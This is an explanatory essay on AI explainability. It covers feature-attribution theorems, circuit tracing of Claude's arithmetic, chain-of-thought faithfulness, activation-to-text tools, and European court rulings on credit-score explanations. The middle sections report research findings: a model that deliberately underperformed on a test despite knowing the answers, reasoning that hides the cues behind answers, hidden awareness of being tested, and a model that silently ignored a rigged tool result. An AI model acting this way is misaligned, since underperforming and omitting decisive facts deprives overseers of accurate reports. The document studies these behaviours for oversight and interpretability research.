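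The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Linear here means that if a model just adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. The theorem also needs two assumptions:

1. The feature can vary continuously around its present value, and some of the reference data lies outside the range that the question is about.
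2. The possible models include ones that behave in any given way within that range and follow straight-line segments outside it. Neural networks of moderate size can do this, but a linear model can't.

A model that uses only income shows why the theorem holds. Under completeness and linearity, income's score must equal the output minus the average output. Suppose two banks have such models, and both give an applicant earning $30,000 571 points, compared with an average of 640. Around $30,000, one bank gives more points for a higher income and the other gives fewer, but differences at much higher incomes keep the averages equal. Income's score is −69 at both banks, so the applicant can't tell from it whether earning a little more would help.

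In general, for any way of drawing a conclusion from the scores,

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1.

Sensitivity is the chance of detecting a behaviour when the model has it, and specificity is the chance of not reporting it when the model doesn't. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, which already reaches the limit.

Both quantities refer to the worst case among all possible models. Real training might rarely produce models like those of the two banks, so the theorem alone doesn't show that SHAP fails in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. They used each method to judge whether raising a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the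 tables, but no method did well on images.

Bilodeau and colleagues cite a published study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain entry criteria had no effect on survival results. The theorem means that such a conclusion needs separate evidence.

They recommend running the model on changed inputs and looking at the results, as in the experiment with Mary's story. If the output can't change faster than a known rate *L*, then *n* random tests detect a sensitive feature with probability

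1 − (1 − 2*ε*/(*Lδ*))ⁿ,

where *δ* is how far the feature may move and *ε* is the size of effect that matters. With *L* = 1, a movement of 5% and an effect of 1%, five tests find the effect 92% of the time. If ten features can change together, reaching 90% takes about 20,000 tests.

### When scores are informative

The theorem doesn't apply to sufficiently simple models. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows that if a smooth model is nearly linear, any complete and linear method that scores unused features as zero must give scores close to the gradient multiplied by the input. However, *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that individual scores can fail even on very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and that scoring features in groups can work better.

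Günther and colleagues ask what someone learns from an explanation. They start with every function that matches the model's output for one input, and remove those that would have received a different explanation. If none can be removed, the explanation is trivial. A plausible explanation that someone invented without looking at the model would be trivial. The rule about going somewhere is also trivial.

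An explanation is informative if the remaining functions are less flexible as a group. Günther and colleagues measure flexibility by how well a group of functions *F* can match random labels:

*R*ₙ(*F*) = E[max over *f* in *F* of (1/*n*) Σ *σ*ᵢ *f*(*x*ᵢ)]

Each *σ*ᵢ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and E is the average over random labels and inputs.

They prove that SHAP is uninformative if the model could be a decision tree of any depth. If the depth has a known limit, SHAP is informative given enough sample points. Gradients are uninformative if the model could be any smooth function, but become informative if there are limits on how fast both the output and the gradient can change.

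SHAP can be uninformative even for additive models like the one for pneumonia, where it correctly recovers each term's contribution relative to the average. If the curves can be arbitrarily jagged, the exact score for age 86 is no guide to age 85. The score is still correct for the patient aged 86, so an uninformative score is not necessarily wrong. The standard for being informative is low in one respect, since any reduction in flexibility counts, however small.

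These results suggest a practical improvement. A developer could publish the scores with a guarantee about the model, such as its maximum depth, or a guarantee about how far the input can change before the scores change much. Günther and colleagues prove that the second kind of guarantee makes gradients informative for functions whose rate of change is limited.

### Retraining the model

If two features are strongly correlated, a model may rely on one of them, and the same kind of model retrained on the same data may rely on the other. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) give a computer-checked proof that no feature ranking can match each model, stay the same after retraining and always put one of the two features ahead of the other. They also surveyed 77 public datasets and found unstable scores in 68% of them.

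Their solution is to average the scores of at least 25 models and report ties where features are interchangeable. One model might return the job box and another the salary box. They would give identical outputs for every real applicant, but the job and salary boxes would score 0.5 and 0 for the first model, and 0 and 0.5 for the second. The average is 0.25 for each box, the same as conditional replacement gives for a single model.

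The average is therefore a good description of what training on this data tends to produce. But a bank normally uses one model to make a decision, and a refused applicant who wants to know what that model did needs the scores for that model, however unstable they are.

### From scores to an answer

Miller's objection applies even if the scores are correct and come from the right model, because the person still has to work out an answer from them. SHAP compares an applicant with the average, which may not be the foil she had in mind.

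Imagine a bank that lends only to people with both a high income and high savings. Half of all applicants have a high income, half have high savings, and the two are unrelated, so the bank accepts a quarter of them. A woman with neither is refused, while her brother, who has both, gets the loan. With acceptance as 1 and refusal as 0, the Shapley values are:

| | Income | Savings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
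| Sister | −0.125 | −0.125 | −0.25 |
| Brother | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.75 |

If she asks why he got the loan and she didn't, she can subtract one row from the other and get 0.5 for each feature. A higher income would change nothing unless she also had higher savings, but the 0.5 makes it look as though a higher income alone would take her halfway to a loan.

She could find this out if the system let her try other values. Afroogh and colleagues cite Hoffman's review of 34 systems that generate explanations, which found that interactive ones contributed most to people's understanding but were the least used. A person could also tell her that the bank requires both. That would answer her question, and she would have trouble working it out from the table, even though every number there is correct.

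## How Claude adds two numbers and how it says it does

Users can ask a language model how it reached an answer. Researchers at Anthropic tried this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that the company released in October 2024. They asked it for 36 + 59 in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got that, it replied that it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1, and then added the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9).

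Schools teach addition this way, and the reply is a sound justification of the answer. But *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced the computation behind "95" and found two parallel paths and no carrying.

One path estimates the sum by adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which gives a number near 92. The other path works out only the last digit. The model has memorised the addition table for single digits, so it gets a sum ending in 5 from numbers ending in 6 and 9. The only number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95. This method doesn't need carrying, because the rough path works with whole numbers instead of columns of digits.

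Claude's reply is partly right, since the model does use a memorised fact about 6 and 9. But it wrongly explains why the answer is 95 rather than 85. According to the reply, the carried 1 turned eight tens into nine. In the computation Lindsey and colleagues describe, 85 ends in the right digit but is too far from the model's rough estimate of 92.

Checking more sums would not show which method the model uses, because both methods give the right answer. The same problem came up with Programs A and D in the story about Mary, where an engineer also had to intervene inside the program.

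Lindsey and colleagues think the reply is wrong because the model learned to add and to explain addition in different ways. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, much as the networks trained on e-SNLI learned to write what people would say. Its method of adding came from adjustments to its parameters, which didn't have to produce the textbook method. The reply is therefore a post-hoc explanation, even though it came from the same model as the answer.

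### A more readable stand-in

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Its attention layers move information between tokens, and its other main layers, called MLPs, use artificial neurons to process the information at each token. Single neurons are hard to interpret because many respond to several seemingly unrelated things.

To get around this, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, train a second network to stand in for the neurons. They call its units features, but these are internal to the network, unlike the features of an input such as the income on a loan form. Training minimises

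*L* = Σ ‖*ŷ*ₗ − *y*ₗ‖² + *λS*

Here *y*ₗ is the output of the original neurons in layer *l*, *ŷ*ₗ is the stand-in's version of it, and the sum runs over all the layers. *S* increases with the activity of the internal features, and *λ* sets the weight of *S*. The first term makes the stand-in accurate, and the second keeps most features inactive at any moment, so people have only about a hundred to examine for each token.

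Atakishiyev and colleagues define a local explanation in the same form, with one term for accuracy and one for simplicity. But theirs compares only outputs, while this one compares what happens in each layer.

The stand-in for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million internal features. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it. For arithmetic, they also plotted each feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. On these plots, a feature for sums near 92 would appear as a diagonal band, and a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 would appear as a grid of evenly spaced dots.

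The stand-in only approximates the original model. In tests on a smaller language model with 18 layers, the best version predicted the same next token as the original for 50% of the prompts. Ameisen and colleagues had left out prompts where the original predicted the next token with very high confidence, so this figure excludes the easiest cases.

To study a single prompt, they therefore correct the stand-in. They add back the difference between its values and those of the original neurons, and copy the original's attention patterns, which determine how information moves between tokens. The corrected version gives exactly the same output as the original for that prompt, so it is behaviourally faithful for that input. Ameisen and colleagues warn that it may still produce that output through a different mechanism, so researchers still have to test for explanatory faithfulness.

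### The graph

The next step is to draw an attribution graph, which shows which internal features influenced which others, and which influenced the output. The strength of the link from a source feature *s* to a target *t* is

*A* = *a*ₛ × *w*

where *a*ₛ is how active the source is and *w* is the weight of the connection between them. The links into a feature add up exactly to its total input, just as the terms of the pneumonia model add up to a patient's score. However, they are exact for the corrected stand-in and not necessarily for Claude.

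Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of links. An algorithm removes the links that contribute little to the output. This typically cuts the number of features and other nodes to a tenth and loses 20% of the behaviour the graph accounts for. The smaller graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links, so the researchers group related features by hand and draw a simplified diagram. The two paths for 36 + 59 come from such a diagram.

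The researchers first traced the sum typed as a bare calculation. They then traced the "95" in the conversation where Claude went on to describe carrying, and found the same features for the inputs, the memorised table and the sum.

### Testing the graph on Claude

A graph of the stand-in is a hypothesis about Claude, so the researchers test it by intervening on Claude itself. Their simplest example is a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, which Claude completes with "Austin". The graph contains a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the features for Texas and activated those for California, Claude answered "Sacramento". Claude evidently used the state as an intermediate step, though the graph also shows a more direct path from Dallas to Austin.

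For addition, they tested the memorised fact about 6 and 9 in a text with no explicit sum. The feature for that pair is also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, just before the year. The year before the journal's founding was 1959, so the model has to add 36 to 59 to predict that the volume appeared in 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

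This is good evidence that the feature affects the last digit, but it isn't evidence against carrying, because 9 + 9 also carries a 1, so someone adding in columns would get 98 too. Swapping in a pair such as 1 and 2 would be more informative. With 36 + 59, a model that carried would lose the carried 1 and answer 83, while a model with a separate path for rough size should answer 93. The main evidence against carrying is the graph, where the rough size of the sum doesn't depend on the last digits.

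Some agreement between the graph and the interventions is guaranteed, because the researchers hold the early layers at chosen values while they intervene, which forces direct effects in those layers to match the graph. They therefore give most weight to changes in Claude's output. They also chose their labels and groups before measuring the effects, so they couldn't adjust them to fit the results.

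### How much the graphs cover

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are successes, and even in those the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), which announced free software for drawing the graphs, likewise states that they only partially reveal a model's steps.

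Copying the attention patterns means the graph can show that information about the 6 and the 9 reached the end of the sum, but not why the model moved it there. The corrections also limit the graph, because they appear in it as nodes that nobody can interpret. When the corrections are large, the graph shows that something influenced the output but not what it was.

Interventions don't always confirm the graph either. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that are active for unfamiliar names and help it decline questions about people it has no information on. Activating these features should have been enough to make it decline a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan, but it wasn't. Many of the interventions that worked had to be much stronger than the features' natural activity, which suggests that the graphs miss part of the mechanism.

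Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of neural networks, thinks researchers may not need a stand-in. He argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons have a single understandable job, which earlier researchers missed. One famous neuron in an image model responds to both animal faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects pointed objects, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. He estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model, have one main meaning. In 2023 he could interpret only 1.7% of that model's neurons.

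If he is right, researchers could trace addition in the original network without worrying that the stand-in works differently. They would still have to find out how the neurons act together. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind objects that researchers may understand only part of what a neuron does, because it could have another role in combination with other neurons.

### What turns the graph into an explanation

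In Miller's terms, the full graph is a causal attribution. It lists thousands of influences on one output.

Lindsey and colleagues selected from that list. They gave groups of features plain names, such as "the sum ends in 5", and left out everything that mattered less. They also used a foil in each case. In the Dallas case, they asked whether the model works out the state first or has simply memorised that Dallas goes with Austin, and they concluded that it does some of both. In the addition case, the foil is the method people learn at school, and the interesting difference is that the model computes the rough size and the last digit along separate paths. Someone who wanted to know why the model answered in digits instead of words would need a different part of the graph.

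This selection depends on judgement, and another team might group the features differently. Lindsey and colleagues call their diagrams "highly distilled and subjectively determined simplifications", but they also published the larger graphs, so readers can check what the diagrams leave out. Claude's reply about carrying is also short, clear and suited to a listener who knows school arithmetic. It selects and conveys causes well, in Miller's sense, but they are the wrong causes.

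### Planting hints

Claude gave its account of the sum after it had answered. Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers call this text a chain of thought, and developers train reasoning models to write long ones. Each token a model writes becomes part of its input for the next one, so a chain of thought can influence the answer, unlike an explanation written afterward.

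In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (a different Chen from the one who studied Shapley values) tested whether such reasoning mentions what influenced the answer. They gave reasoning models questions with and without a planted hint. As in the tests with inserted words, if a model switched to the hinted answer, faithful reasoning should mention the hint. The measure is

share admitted = switches where the reasoning mentions using the hint ÷ all switches to the hinted answer

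For example, if a model switched its answer on 50 questions and mentioned the hint on 20 of them, the share would be 40%. Questions where the hint had no effect don't count, because there was no influence to mention. The study's title, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, states its main conclusion.

Earlier work found something similar in models without this training. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) cites a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues in which models based their answers on superficial cues in the prompt and then wrote reasoning that rationalised those answers.

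Training models to reason at length seems to help. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a test of three reasoning models that found them substantially more faithful than ordinary ones. But that test used only one set of exam questions and one type of hint, in which the prompt indicates that the user favours a particular answer. A model that mentions a user's opinion might still not mention a hint suggesting that it had obtained the answer improperly.

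Planted hints are also artificial. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for unfaithful reasoning without them, for instance by asking pairs of questions that can't both have the same answer. Suppose a model answers "yes" to both "Is river A longer than river B?" and "Is river B longer than river A?" If it supports each answer with a different argument, the arguments probably didn't produce the answers. The study found that reasoning models are generally more faithful here too, but still not entirely.

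A model's reasoning sometimes contains the truth when its answer doesn't. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems, in which a model listed all ten correct answers to a test in its reasoning, then submitted only five and changed two of those to wrong ones. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines such gaps in models that anyone can download. Someone who reads only the final answer would miss them, so researchers have to specify which text they are judging.

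*Lie to Me* also distinguishes faithfulness from *monitorability*, which is whether someone reading a model's reasoning can catch what they need to. The reasoning can look faithful in every sentence and still be hard to monitor if it leaves out a decisive factor.

### When the model needs the written steps

The carrying reply and the hint tests are limited evidence about written reasoning in general, because in both cases the model could produce the answer without the text. Claude 3.5 Haiku had already added 36 and 59 when it described carrying, and a model can copy a hinted answer without reasoning about it. On harder tasks, the model may need to write down intermediate results and read them back, as a person does with pencil and paper, which would make the text part of the computation.

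In 2025, Von Arx, Deng and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argued that a model's written reasoning may be highly informative despite being unfaithful by the usual tests. A person overseeing a model mainly needs it to be unable to do something complicated and harmful without writing about it, and doesn't need to know every influence on its answer.

Researchers can test whether a written step affects a model's answer by changing that step. Suppose a model has to add 36 and 59, multiply the result by 7 and subtract 48. It writes 95, then 665, then 617. Researchers then change the 95 to 96 and let the model continue from there. If the model uses the written sum, it will get 672 and then 624. If it still answers 617, it must have got that number from somewhere else.

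In 2023, Lanham and colleagues made changes of this kind by cutting a model's reasoning short, inserting mistakes and rewording it. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* reports that the models could often still reach the correct answer, which suggests that they didn't always need the written reasoning. *Lie to Me* reports that the results depend on the combination of model, task and structure of the reasoning, so a single faithfulness score for a model would be misleading.

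The answer may also stay the same because the model read "36 + 59 = 96", noticed the mistake and corrected it, in which case it did use the text. The version of program A with a backup procedure raised the same difficulty.

I think the defence is right about tasks that a model can't do without writing. In the three-step calculation, a change in the answer from 617 to 624 would show that the written 95 was a cause of the answer, but not how the model got 95. If Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote "36 + 59 = 95" as a step, that line could be a faithful account of which result it used next, while the sum still came from the two parallel paths. Written reasoning can therefore explain how one step leads to another without explaining how the model carries out each step.

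Models are becoming able to take larger steps without writing them down. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. It also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's. The defence still applies to whatever these models can't do in one step, but a task that once required visible reasoning may no longer require it.

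### Translating internal activity into text

In a December 2026 update, Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had turned away from its long-term aim of fully explaining neural networks, which had proved difficult. The team now concentrates on work that can improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Lindsey thinks translating a model's internal activity into ordinary text is more promising. Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on such tools, but the team doesn't think they are reliable enough to be the main defence.

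*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one of these tools. The tool takes the list of numbers that represents a model's internal state at one token in a middle-to-late layer. A copy of the model, the verbaliser, turns the numbers into a description in words. A second copy, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to recover the numbers. Training rewards descriptions that make this possible.

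As Anthropic explains in its summary for general readers, nobody knows what a model's internal state really means, so nobody can check a description directly. Reconstruction provides an indirect check. If *h* is the original list of numbers, *ĥ* the reconstruction and *h̄* the average over many texts, the score is

1 − E‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² / E‖*h* − *h̄*‖²

where E means the average over many examples. A reconstructor that always guessed *h̄* would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The trained systems reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

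This ties the text to the model in a way that training on human explanations doesn't, because the score depends on the state of the network. However, the text doesn't have to be true to score well. The two copies could in principle develop a private code that carries the information in odd phrasing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by rewording the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

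The descriptions contain some made-up details. When the text was about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Broad themes are right more often than details, and a claim that recurs over several tokens is more likely to be true than one that appears once. The researchers could check these patterns only for claims about the text, which they can read. They have no such check for claims about what the model believes or intends.

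The researchers could test whether a description identifies something that affects the output. Claude Opus 4.6, a newer model, had to complete a rhyme after "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the end of that line, the description already mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, converted both versions back into numbers, and added the difference to the model's internal state. In about half of attempts, the model no longer ended the poem with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings.

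The method can also detect things missing from the model's written reasoning. In one safety test, Claude Opus 4.6 learned that an engineer who planned to shut it down was having an affair, which it could have used to blackmail him. It declined to do so, and its written reasoning never mentioned that the situation might be a test. But the description of its internal state included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". The Decoder reports that in ten of 16 evaluations, the descriptions indicated awareness of a test in more than 5% of transcripts, while the written reasoning hardly ever mentioned it in most of those evaluations.

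A description that mentions a test could also be invented. To check, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made the tests more realistic, and such mentions became rarer. The method flagged only two of 50 transcripts of ordinary programming work, both conversations about designing evaluations.

Even an accurate description covers the model's state at only one moment. It doesn't show which parts of that state led to the output, so the researchers sometimes combine it with an attribution graph. In one case, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool that runs code. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy.

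The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it used the tool and then relied on that result. They also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore think the model registered the mismatch at that point and had not planned to deceive anyone. The attribution graph supported the idea that the model worked out 491 first. Features for a number ending in 91 were active while the model was still reading the problem, and they influenced the answer more strongly than the features for the tool's 92. If the user had asked where 491 came from, "I ran the code" would have been a plausible reply, and the model had run it, but the number came from the earlier calculation.

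## A refused phone contract: what European law counts as an explanation

A company's account of a result can also differ from the calculation that produced it. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit rating company, had rated her credit as too poor. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting", and it sent her a score indicating that her credit was very good.

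Her case led to *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), in which the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, set out what a company has to tell someone in her position. The judgment identifies her only as CK.

### The right to "meaningful information"

CK relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Where the law allows such a decision because of a contract or the person's consent, that person can still contest the result, give their own view and ask for a human to intervene. Article 15(1)(h) entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

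The word "explanation" appears in the GDPR only in Recital 71, part of its non-binding introduction. Scholars therefore disagreed about whether people had a right to an explanation. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) describes one side as seeing only a limited right to be informed and the other a full right to explanation. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), Selbst and Powles argued in 2017 that the GDPR's rights, taken together, required explanation in practice.

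Another difficulty was that Dun & Bradstreet had only supplied a rating, while the phone company had refused the contract. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, the Court of Justice ruled that a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if the company that receives the score relies heavily on it.

### What CK asked for

Austria's data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give CK the information. The company went to court, arguing that it didn't have to tell her any more because of a trade secret. It lost in 2019. But Vienna's city council, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had already done enough, even though the company had told her nothing new.

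CK challenged that decision, and the Vienna court asked an expert what the company would have to disclose. The expert listed the data the company had used about her, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of the scores the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check this information.

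The Vienna court saw clear signs that the company had told CK something untrue, since a person with very good credit should have been able to get a €10 contract. It asked the Court of Justice how much she was entitled to know, and whether she had a right to be able to verify it.

### What the judges required

The judges held that the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of how the automated decision works and of its result. The company has to explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data to reach that result. The explanation must be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible.

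The judges interpreted "meaningful" partly by comparing translations of the law. The Dutch and Portuguese versions use words for "useful", the Romanian one uses a word for "relevant", and the Spanish and Polish ones stress importance. The English and German words can mean either that the information is understandable or that it has some value. The judges treated all these meanings as complementary.

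They gave more weight to the purpose of the right, which is mainly to let people express their view of a decision and contest it. CK couldn't do either effectively without understanding the reasons for the decision.

Sending her a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. So some of the information the expert's list asked for would not, by itself, count as an explanation under the law. But the judges expressly ruled that a company can't use the complexity of its system as an excuse for not explaining.

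They also suggested that the Vienna court could accept as a sufficient explanation the company telling CK how far different data about her would have led to a different result. The loan applicant with 571 points, for example, might be told that she would have scored 612 if she had lived at her address for eight years.

### "Actually applied"

Under this phrase, a justification alone is not enough. Suppose Dun & Bradstreet had replied that young people who move often are more likely to miss payments. If its system had used neither her age nor her moves, that reply would not describe the procedure the company had applied, even if it were true.

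The judges' treatment of the facts supports this reading, though they don't use the words "justification" or "faithful". They left it to the Vienna court to decide whether the company's account was false. But they held that if the actual profiling had produced a different result from the one the company gave CK, the company had to explain the difference and how it had reached the actual result. An account of a calculation that would have rated her credit as very good can't explain why she was refused the contract.

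This question is also contrastive in Miller's sense, because an answer has to explain why one calculation rated her a bad risk when another rated her a good one.

US law requires lenders to give rejected applicants the "principal reasons" for the refusal. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out that if these reasons didn't have to be faithful to the actual decision, a lender that refused someone because of a protected characteristic, such as race, could give a harmless reason instead.

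*Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* argues for justifiable AI in law instead of explainable AI. A justification would help CK argue about whether the refusal was right. But it can't show her whether the company used wrong data or data it had no right to use, which she would also want to know.

### "Intelligible"

The second requirement rules out a list that CK can't understand, but not every list. The judges objected to length and complexity, but didn't raise Miller's objection that a list leaves the listener to select the causes that answer her question.

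One passage requires that people can understand which of their data the company used, and a list would be enough for that. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release with no legal force, adds that they must understand how the company used the data. The ruling supports this addition, since a list of data doesn't describe a procedure. But the bank's list of points is short and clear, and describes how the model used the data. It would probably satisfy the judges, although it doesn't explain why the applicant's brother got the loan.

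The suggestion about different data comes closer to Miller's view, but the judges said only that the Vienna court could accept such information. They also didn't say which changes a company should mention. Either a higher income or a longer time at one address might have changed the result, and the company could choose to mention whichever suits it.

The judges' standard depends on what a person needs to contest a decision, whereas Miller's depends on what that person asked and already knows. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* attributes a standard similar to the judges' to Edwards and Veale (2017), for whom an accurate attribution isn't a meaningful explanation if the person can't use it to contest, correct or object.

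The US rules are closer to accepting a bare list of factors. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* notes that a lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. Under the official commentary, for example, a lender can pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below either the average for all applicants or the average for people who only just passed.

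The two methods can give different reasons for the same refusal. Suppose all applicants average 640 points and those who barely pass average 600:

| Compared with | Income | Debts | Time at address | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | −20 | −12 | **−37** | −69 |
| Applicants who barely passed | **−18** | −1 | −10 | −29 |

The main reason is time at address in the first row and income in the second. Both rows describe the model correctly, but the second suits someone who wants to know why she fell short of a pass.

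### Explanations that only approximate the model

The judges say nothing about post-hoc methods. If a lender uses a large neural network and explains a refusal with LIME, the explanation describes a simpler model that the lender didn't use to make the decision. On a strict reading, such an explanation doesn't describe the procedure "actually applied".

A lender could reply that every concise explanation leaves something out and that the judges asked for principles as well as procedure. The judges also cited official guidelines from 2018 that say a company doesn't necessarily have to give a complex explanation of its algorithm or disclose all of it. This reply is partly convincing, but leaving out details is different from describing another model, and the judgment contains no test for how far an explanation may depart from the original model.

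Telling someone how different data would have changed the result avoids part of this problem. The lender can run the real model on the changed data, so each statement can be exactly right even if nobody understands the network. However, as with programs A and D, this information describes the model's outputs, not how it reaches them. The judges evidently thought it could be enough for someone like CK, even though the word "procedure" also suggests the steps the model takes.

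The Vienna court had also asked whether CK must be able to check that the decision was based on the information she received. The judges replied that another part of Article 15 lets people check that their *personal data* is correct. That doesn't help someone whose data is correct but who suspects that the explanation is false. CK had reason to be suspicious only because her good score was hard to reconcile with the refusal. If the company had sent her a bad score with an invented reason, she would have had little cause to doubt it.

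### Trade secrets

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if that access would compromise a company's trade secret. The judges held that the GDPR doesn't allow a general rule like this. A company that wants to keep something secret has to show it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The same applies to information about other people, such as the list of scores that the expert wanted.

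This lets someone outside the company compare the real calculation with what the company told the customer. The Vienna court had asked whether an authority or court should use this procedure to check that the explanation was accurate. The judges mention only the weighing of interests, so they don't clearly require such a check.

The weighing can still favour the company. In March 2026, in a case about the credit agency CRIF, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court held that partial scores and components of a calculation can remain secret if they would reveal a protected method. This comes from Extrajournal's *CRIF verteidigt seine Auskünfte vor dem VwGH mit Baker McKenzie* (2026), which relies on CRIF's own account of its victory. A customer may need those partial scores to see what counted against her.

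### Did the score cause the refusal?

Later rulings have focused on when a company owes an explanation at all. In a judgment of 11 June 2026, the same Austrian court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), considered the case of a man whose score a mail-order company had looked up in 2019. A bad score could have led the company to automatically refuse to let him pay by instalments or invoice. A lower court thought this possibility was enough to oblige the company to explain, but the Verwaltungsgerichtshof required an actual decision that had affected him.

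People therefore have to show that the score led to a refusal before they can demand an explanation of the score. That link is a causal attribution about an event in the world, and it is hard to prove for someone who doesn't know how the shop or bank decided.

On 21 October 2026, in four cases against SCHUFA, Germany's Federal Court of Justice made it easier to prove that a score was decisive. Courts should presume it was if SCHUFA sent the score to a company and the company turned the person down at around the same time, as dpa-AFX's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* reports. Timing alone is weak evidence of a cause, since the company might have refused for another reason, but the company and SCHUFA are better placed than the person to show that.

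SCHUFA won its appeals because the lower court hadn't examined whether the scores had harmed the four people. But *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026) reports that where a score was decisive, SCHUFA must explain how it rated each type of data and how it weighed these ratings against each other. It can't refuse merely by calling its method a trade secret. The judges found the letters it had sent in 2023 insufficient, although they contained a risk rating for each type of data, according to Reuters' *Schufa erzielt am BGH Teilerfolg über Auskunftspflicht* (2026).

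The German judges also doubted whether the right covers the "base score", which SCHUFA calculates only for consumers themselves. As in CK's case, the number a person sees may not be the one a company used to decide about her.

A lower German court had already required a more individual explanation in November 2025. PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* describes someone with a score of 85.96% whose loan application had failed. The court held that SCHUFA should have explained which factors and weights produced that score.

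Critics think the German courts are still too cautious. Shortly before the October ruling, Janal wrote in *Der Ineffektivitätsgrundsatz in der deutschen Schufa-Rechtsprechung* (2026) that most civil courts had carried on as before despite the European judgments. Martin Baumann of the privacy organisation noyb told the Berliner Morgenpost (*Schufa*) that requiring people to first show serious harm gradually erodes their right.

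A new German law, which takes effect on 20 November 2026, drops that requirement. Reuters reports that it obliges SCHUFA to explain its calculations even if no one has been refused a contract because of a score.

In March 2026, SCHUFA also introduced a score that adds up points for 12 criteria, instead of using about 250, so that people can recalculate it themselves, according to Mondaq's *The 2026 SCHUFA Score Reforms And Implications For Financial Services Firms*. This makes the score intrinsically interpretable, so explaining it doesn't require an approximation. But the score doesn't explain a bank's decision if the bank combines it with other information. SCHUFA also doesn't plan to retire the old score completely until the end of 2028.

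### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, a separate law, contains another right to an explanation. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* gives the text, which differs from the GDPR on several points:

| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| **Who may ask** | The person whose data the company used | Anyone affected by the decision |
| **Which decisions** | Automated ones with legal or similarly significant effects | Ones based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, with such effects, if the person thinks they harm her health, safety or fundamental rights |
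| **Who must answer** | Whoever controls the use of the data | Whoever used the AI system and made the decision |
| **What they must explain** | The procedure and principles actually applied | The AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision |

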